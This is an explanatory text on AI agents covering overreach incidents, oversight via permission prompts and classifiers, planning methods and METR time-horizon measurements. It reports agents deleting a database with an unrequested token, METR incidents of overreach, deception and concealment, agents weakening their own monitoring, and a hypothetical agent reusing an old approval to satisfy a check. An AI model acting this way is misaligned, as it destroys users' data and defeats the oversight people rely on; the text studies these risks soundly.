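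*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, differs from Crane's on some points. Crane was writing roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane says every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required.

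When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he treats as a confession. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model could only draw on the record in its context, much as an outsider reading it would.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how much an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. By its own account, it wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to the test system. But nobody had asked it to delete any volume or to use that token, so it would have overreached even if the assumption had been right. A less capable agent might have stopped when the credentials didn't match.

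### METR's catalogue

Overreach made up about a tenth of the mostly minor failures in the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects more serious cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention.

METR scores each incident on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope and one for what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox as an example of overreach and lying to users as an example of deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They measure the agent's conduct, so an incident can do enormous damage and still score low.

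Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing logs. In October 2026, however, OpenAI reported that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

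The catalogue can't be used to estimate rates or compare companies. Of its incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and only three from OpenAI. That probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their models behave. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

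METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The catalogue began as part of a wider assessment of four AI developers, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies could redact information or withdraw without public notice.

### Fixing the model or the harness

Better training can help a model stay within its scope. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember made a model behave as intended for longer. But a model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context, as the Replit agent did. Crane concludes that instructions to a model "are advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems the model acts on must enforce the limits.

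He is right about PocketOS. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and so would other uses of least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its current task requires. Railway has also changed its system so that anyone can undo a deletion within 48 hours, whether a person or an agent requested it.

Access limits would have helped less with the folder of five files, because the agent needs permission to delete files there and no simple rule distinguishes .env.old from the junk files. A harness could make deleted files recoverable, but only the model or the user can judge which ones to delete.

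Having the user approve every action doesn't reliably solve this, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

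Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a separate model that checks actions before the harness carries them out. It blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells this product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. People protecting their own database would probably do better, though perhaps not after dozens of prompts.

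The classifier does somewhat worse on real overreach. In earlier tests, which Anthropic published when it introduced the feature, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It usually classed the missed actions as dangerous but wrongly treated them as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The classifier, like the agent, has to work out what belongs in *A*.

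Users might read prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach, but they suggest that people read the plans. On the Lisbon trip, a harness could allow calendar lookups and fare searches without asking, and stop for approval only before payment. If it showed which card it was about to charge, the user would have a good chance of noticing if the card belonged to a colleague.

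## Planning the steps towards a goal

If a harness asks for approval only before payment, an agent booking a group trip has already made most of the important choices by the time a person reviews them. It has chosen dates, ruled out most flights and decided whose ticket to buy first. Each step can be permitted and sensible on its own, but the trip can still fail because the steps don't fit together.

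### What a planning problem consists of

Automated planning is a branch of AI much older than language models, and its researchers describe problems in a standard form. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give it five parts:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world
- *s*₀, the starting state
- *G*, the set of states that count as reaching the goal
- *A*, the set of actions
- *f*, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state

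Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it, and the goal holds after the last one. If actions have costs, the best plan is the one with the lowest total cost.

In the starting state of the Lisbon trip, nobody has a ticket and the team has, say, €3,000 for flights. The action "buy a flight" has three preconditions: the seat is still available, the fare fits the remaining money, and the meeting date is certain. Its effects are that one person has a seat and the team has less money. The goal is that all six people are in Lisbon, with somewhere to sleep, before the meeting starts.

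Suppose the search returns 20 flights for each of the six people. If the choices were independent, the agent could find the best flight for each person by looking at only 120 flights. But the team shares a budget, so a direct flight for one person may use up the money that would spare another a night in an airport. The agent therefore has to choose among 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations. If it assumed the eight names on the mailing list were the team, there would be 20⁸, or 25.6 billion.

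A good algorithm can avoid checking every combination by adding one traveller at a time and keeping, for each total spent so far, only the most convenient combination. If it counts in whole euros, this takes about 3,000 × 20 × 6 = 360,000 steps for six people. But the shortcut works only if the budget is the only link between the choices. If two colleagues also have to share a taxi from the airport, the algorithm has to track arrival times as well, which takes more steps.

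Carrying out a plan is a separate ability from making one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that models would make mistakes over a long series of steps even with a perfect plan.

### Deciding one step at a time

The simplest method is to plan only the next step. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a short thought, take an action, read the result and repeat, which is essentially the loop that agents run today. Formally, it added *L*, the set of all possible pieces of text, to the set of actions *A*. A thought is an action from *L*. It changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and influences later choices. The Lisbon agent might write "the meeting starts at nine on the 14th, so everyone has to arrive on the 13th" and then search for flights on that date.

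With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points on a simulated online shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed this performance to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, disputing that it came from mixing thoughts and actions. The objection probably matters less for current agents, which learn to work in a loop during training.

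ReAct calls the model for every action and chooses each action without planning far ahead. The Lisbon agent may buy a cheap ticket for Tuesday and only then discover that nobody from the third city can arrive before Wednesday. ReAct can also get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of its wrong answers on a question-answering test and found that 47% came from faulty reasoning, including these loops. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

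### Plans, subgoals and search

An agent can instead write the whole plan before it acts, which settles many steps in one model call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) points out that calling the model for every action makes long jobs slow and expensive. The drawback of planning everything first is rigidity. If the plan assumes that a meeting ends at four and it ends at six, every return flight in the plan is wrong.

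A written plan does give the user a chance to catch that assumption. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that let software developers challenge an agent's assumptions, edit parts of its plan and add criteria for success before the agent started work. The developers reported more control but also spent more time reviewing.

Splitting the goal into subgoals makes planning easier. If two people leave from each of the three cities, the agent can plan each city separately and compare 3 × 20² = 1,200 combinations instead of 64 million. It might give each city a budget of €1,000, and it could hand each city to a different agent. But then money left over in one city can't pay for a better flight from another. The method breaks down when subgoals interact like this, and the agent has to do extra work to make the parts fit together.

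Search deals with such interactions by comparing several partial plans before committing to one. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, demonstrated this on the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Their program worked as follows:

1. The model proposes several possible first calculations.
2. It rates each one three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.
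3. The program keeps the five best and discards the rest.
4. The model proposes next calculations from each of those five, and the process repeats until one number is left.

GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning. About 60% of the single-line attempts had already failed after the first calculation, so an early choice can matter a lot. The method requires many model calls. If each of the five partial solutions leads to eight proposals, a single round produces 40 proposals and 120 ratings.

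Search also depends on accurate ratings, because an agent that wrongly rates a good plan "impossible" will discard it. Search works best when the agent can try options without committing to them. For example, an agent can compare ten itineraries before booking, but it can't buy tickets for all ten and return the ones it doesn't want.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared these methods on the same tasks. Several did about equally well on short tasks. On longer ALFWorld tasks, success rates fell sharply for agents that worked step by step, even if they were given a plan first. The rates fell much less for agents that kept to a hierarchy of subgoals or searched over several plans. On ALFWorld, search also scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher than having a judge pick the best of three independent step-by-step attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain its advantage.

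### Pairing the model with a planner or a checker

Classical planners are programs that search for plans using formal rules. Many guarantee that any plan they return is valid, and that they will find a plan if one exists and they have enough time. Unlike language models, they can't interpret ordinary language, such as an email about a trip to Lisbon.

LLM+P combines a language model with a planner. The model translates the request into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, the planner finds a plan, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time, LLM+P found the shortest plan in 90% of tasks. GPT-4 alone found the shortest plan in 15% and a valid plan of any length in 30%. In a domain about painting floor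 tiles, both scored zero.

LLM+P needs an expert to write down the actions, preconditions and effects for each domain. It also needs a worked example of the translation. Without one, it solved no problems in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 made up a condition called "empty" and left out the fact that one of the blocks was on the table. The planner's guarantee covers only the problem it receives. If the translation of the Lisbon request leaves out the company's ban on non-refundable fares, the planner will probably choose them, since they are cheaper.

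*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of software critics checks it. Hard critics check things like dates and budgets, and soft critics judge style. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

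In Blocksworld, this raised success to 82% within 15 rounds. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting method had got GPT-3.5 Turbo to only 0.7%. Critics improved results about sixfold within ten rounds, but the great majority of plans still failed. Each round requires another model call, and someone has to write the critics. The loop fails if the model never proposes a good plan, and it can't catch a mistake that no critic covers. For example, if no critic checks the number of beds, the loop may accept a plan that books four beds for six people.

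### Planning inside the model's reasoning

In 2023, programmers had to build search around the model. Reinforcement learning has since moved much of that search into the model's own reasoning. When a model reasons at length before answering, the attempts in which it checks its work and backtracks from dead ends tend to score better. Training rewards those attempts, so the habits become more common. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned to verify its work and backtrack purely from such rewards.

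A reasoning model can compare several itineraries before it makes its first tool call, without a separate program to manage them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists higher cost and limited transparency as the drawbacks. The cost also varies, because the model writes more on problems that are harder for it.

### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, became the best-known sceptic about planning by language models. He and his colleagues argued that models retrieve plans resembling ones in their training data instead of working them out. For example, a model may be able to list everything that goes into a wedding but not put the steps in an order that works. They also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be doing principled reasoning, since some problems need far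 more computation than others.

PlanBench, a benchmark developed in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It also includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that disguises the names of the actions and conditions, which makes no difference to a classical planner. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. If the models had been working out their plans from the rules, the new names should have mattered much less.

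Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) replied in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that the right prompting was enough to beat human baselines on planning benchmarks. Reasoning models were a bigger challenge to the sceptics. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues called this a "quantum improvement" and accepted that o1 seemed to be a different kind of system, but also found serious weaknesses. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. When they made 100 problems impossible, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, while a classical planner solved all 600 on a personal computer for practically nothing, taking about a quarter of a second each.

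Later models have overcome much of this. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A separate program checked every plan.

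| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the disguised names, so memory may have helped it there. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with normal names, which recall of familiar plans can't easily explain.

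Models still differ a lot in how well they plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks across four PlanBench sets on its own and gained nothing from a classical planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but with a planner it solved every task in three of the sets and over 90% in the fourth. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems, and success fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. This shows that familiar words can still matter, but the drop is far larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so they may matter less for the strongest models.

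The claim that language models can't plan was reasonable for the models of early 2024 but is wrong for the best ones now. The argument about time per token is also much weaker now that models can write thousands of tokens about a hard problem and only a few about an easy one. The sceptics' advice to use an external check where one exists is still sound, because a model can't guarantee that its plan is valid.

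Corrêa and colleagues also counted any valid plan as a success, even if it included unnecessary steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch. Classical planners remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan. This matters because a user who says "keep it cheap" wants something close to the best plan, not just a valid one.

### When the plan stops working

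A plan may become useless when a fare goes up or a meeting moves. *PreFlect* (2026) describes a replanning procedure in which the agent notices that it has stalled or that a step is no longer possible, works out why the plan fails, writes a new plan and carries on.

Agents often fail when something changes partway through a task and breaks the obvious plan. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 227 such tasks. In one, the agent has to buy the cheapest flight, but the prices change before it has paid. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. Agents typically failed because they acted on out-of-date information, misjudged what had changed, or didn't check whether the new plan had worked. Since every task includes a disruption, the score is weak evidence of how well agents do ordinary jobs, and newer models may well do better.

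Once an agent has noticed the problem, it has to decide how much of the plan to change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested this on 500 travel itineraries that had each lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. In 125 of them no repair was possible, and the right response was to say so. They compared three approaches:

| Approach | Handled correctly | Original arrangements kept in successful repairs |
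|---|---|---|
| A model extracts the requirements and a solver plans the trip again | 84.6–97.0% | 65% |
| A classical program repairs the affected part, with no language model | 96.8% | 93% |
| A model edits the itinerary directly | 67.0–88.6% | 92–93% |

The ranges cover three models. At its best, replanning the trip succeeded as often as repairing it, but it replaced about a third of what the traveller had already accepted. For the Lisbon team, one cancelled flight could then mean new flights for colleagues whose tickets were unaffected, plus cancellation fees. The solver did this because its instructions didn't require it to preserve anything. Adding a penalty for each changed booking would probably help.

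Sometimes the user changes things while an agent is working. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 software repair tasks in which a simulated user edited the code the agent was looking at and sent a message about the change. The edits were plausible and averaged about seven lines, but they conflicted with the task. They lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each fell by less than two points, while the weakest model's fell by 16.5.

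When the simulated user made harmless edits instead, the average across seven models hardly changed, so the interruption itself wasn't the problem. Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model could solve without interference. In 63.3% of these runs, the agent had left the conflicting code in place. Opus 4.8 usually challenged the edit, but when it failed, it had often replaced the edit with something else that was wrong.

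These edits were deliberately wrong, so an agent scores best by overriding the user. In real projects, the user may have a good reason for the change. If the user swaps the Lisbon hotel while the agent is booking flights, the agent shouldn't silently swap it back, even if the new hotel costs more. It should check whether the new booking still fits the dates and, if it doesn't, ask the user.

### How better planning changes the risks

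When an agent books a trip to Lisbon for six colleagues on one budget, planning well makes it less likely to buy tickets before the date is certain or leave two people stranded when the money runs out. But a planning problem can be defined for any goal, good or bad, so the same skills would also help a fraudster coordinate purchases on several stolen cards.

A plan does little damage on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger comes mainly from connecting planning to execution and from the authority people give the system. It therefore recommends assessing an agent's permission to act separately from its reliability, because an agent may have permission to continue even as its errors accumulate.

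Harmless goals can also lead to harmful subgoals. If an action's precondition isn't met, meeting it becomes a subgoal. Many actions require a password, a payment card or someone's approval, so gaining access is a useful step towards very different goals. The agent at PocketOS needed a credential to delete a storage volume, so it went looking for one.

Suppose any Lisbon fare above €400 needs a manager's approval, and the agent can read the manager's mail. It could ask for approval, or find an old approval for another trip and attach that. Either would satisfy a booking system that only checks for an attachment. The agent will treat the two differently only if its training or instructions rule out the second, or the harness blocks it. A better planner will find more workarounds like this, including ones that the people who set the limits never considered.

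Reading the agent's plan or reasoning may reveal such a step before the agent takes it. But this safeguard is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A booking system that confirms each approval with the manager would stop the agent from misusing an old one, whether or not the agent had written down its plan.

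## Completing long tasks

An agent with a good plan can still fail at a long task, because it has many chances to make a mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. A current model can easily find one flight to Lisbon, but booking the whole trip might take 100 searches, forms and confirmations, and a wrong date in one of them can spoil the trip.

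### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of *n* steps is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time.

Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. If this agent repairs nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 100 steps 0.999^100 ≈ 90% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time, which is how often it completed 100 steps without repairs. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would only raise its score from 99% to 99.9%.

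An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can still undo it. An agent that books a hotel for the wrong week receives a normal confirmation, not the error message it would get for a declined card, and the rate may be non-refundable.

The formula also holds only if errors at different steps are independent, which they often aren't. If an agent misreads the meeting date in 1% of runs, gets every step wrong in those runs, and makes no other mistakes, its average accuracy per step is 99%. But it completes 99% of its 100-step jobs, rather than the 37% the formula gives. You therefore can't work out how often an agent will finish a long task from its accuracy on single steps unless you also know how its errors cluster.

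Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needed no planning, in which a model looked up numbers and kept a running total over many turns. Models made more mistakes when the history contained wrong answers, and larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Most current agents run on models that reason this way, so they are probably less prone to it. They can still rely on an earlier mistake, however. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it chose a faulty setting and drew conclusions from the results.

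### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Let *t* be the length of a task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of that time, its chance of success is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is the length of task it completes half the time. Success decays like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional *T*₅₀. To find the longest task the agent completes with probability *q*, solve for *t*:

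*t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*q*).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours then has an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. An agent that often completes half a day's work may therefore be dependable only for very short tasks, which matters a lot if the work includes payments.

### How METR measures time horizons

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Agents then try each task, usually six times. An automatic check scores the result, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

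METR then fits a curve for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and *β* sets how quickly its success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

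An agent with a two-hour horizon typically needs much less than two hours for a two-hour task, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor can it necessarily replace two hours of an employee's work. METR's testers come to each task without background, as a new hire would, so someone who knows the project might need much less time.

METR's curve differs from Ord's. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the rest of the curve:

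| GPT-5 | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Success on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon | 6% | 24% |

The 30-second figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

METR's curve is flatter because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases,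 while METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

Many failures that look like bad luck come from an agent's lasting weakness on particular tasks. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, and an agent that has booked one trip correctly is more likely to book a similar one correctly than its average score suggests.

### What the measurements show

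These are some of METR's estimates from early 2026. All but the last come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a suite of 228 tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
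| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the comparison with Ord's model because METR had changed the tasks, which raised the estimate by 55%.

The intervals were so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Just 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By May 2026, METR was marking any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

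It responded in November with a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates of the doubling time were about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and, with the 228-task suite, 4.3 months since 2023. Progress also continued in models that weren't yet public. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

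Agents did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore shouldn't be applied to this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

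It may not make sense to extend the scale to months or years. Cotra points out that several people can't easily share the work of debugging a single fault, but teams routinely split up a project that would take one person a year. If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

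### Problems with the scale

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether equal distances on METR's chart mean equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people much longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

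This is also a problem for the constant-hazard model. Under that model, an agent with a 15-minute half-life should complete 91% of two-minute tasks and 25% of half-hour ones, which would be hard to reconcile with the tasks being nearly equally difficult. At least for short tasks, the time a human takes is only a rough measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it gave better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Today's agents are well beyond that range, so the correction changes the chart's older points more than its latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that METR can't assume the relationship stays regular for longer tasks, where another flat or steep stretch could appear.

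The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

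The trend is better established than any particular model's time horizon. It's reasonable to conclude that agents can do much longer software tasks than they could a year ago, but not that a given model's limit is 12 hours of work rather than 20.

### Long tasks at work

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed work given to them by OpenAI's own researchers. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

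Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. Hong and colleagues found that the agents could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information. No model passed the November follow-up, in which Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Agents with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

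### Do benchmark horizons mislead?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would be about 12 minutes. He also argues that the gap is growing and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong data.

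Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that he may have used the wrong measure, because he converted scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons instead of using direct measurements. This makes the exact ratios doubtful, but only an enormous conversion error could remove a 33-fold gap.

Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Impossible tasks shorten an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 5 hours. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, its 80% horizon drops from 1.6 hours to 26 minutes, while its 50% horizon only falls to 3.8 hours. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

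Comparing the horizons at 50% success is therefore fairer. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February, and a doubling every 3.6 months would bring the best models to more than 50 hours by October. This is a crude comparison between different companies' models, but the gap is around twentyfold, too large for impossible tasks to explain.

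Some of the gap probably arises because METR measures a task by how long it would take a newcomer, and a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day or more. The rest probably reflects the difference between tidy tasks and messy ones. METR acknowledges this difference and has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam is right that nobody should use a benchmark horizon to decide how large a job to hand over.

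His claim about slower growth is less secure. The rise in success from 23% to 46% in seven months implies different growth rates, depending on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If agents are equally likely to fail at every point in a task, the horizon doubled in about seven and a half months. If success falls with the slope of METR's curve for GPT-5, the horizon doubled in just under four months, close to the benchmark rate. Naam's own comparison uses the horizon at 80% success, and impossible tasks can keep that horizon short even as agents improve.

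The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) would be the best place to check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use the same assessment to support the opposite conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. All of them now expect that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

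Both sets of findings could be true. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks can still speed up research if a researcher can start ten at once and quickly discard the failures. It is much less useful when checking takes as long as doing the work, or when a failed attempt does damage. Booking six flights is closer to the second case, because repeated attempts could mean buying several sets of tickets.

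### The effect on risk

As agents become better at long tasks, people will let them take more steps between checks. A developer who checks an agent's work every ten steps may let a better agent run for 1,000. If an error is equally likely at any step, the average number of steps the agent takes after an error and before the next check rises from about five to about 500. Many of those steps may depend on the error, so the developer finds it later and has more work to redo.

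The remaining errors are also harder to find. At the earlier rates, an agent that works for 1,000 steps makes ten errors and repairs nine. It didn't notice the tenth, so its final report probably won't mention that error. The user has to find one mistake in a long record of work that otherwise looks competent.

An agent with a longer time horizon fails less often on a given task, but its overall failure rate may not drop if users start giving it larger tasks. If it once failed on 10% of small tasks and now fails on 10% of large ones, its failure rate is the same, and each failure may involve more money, files or people.

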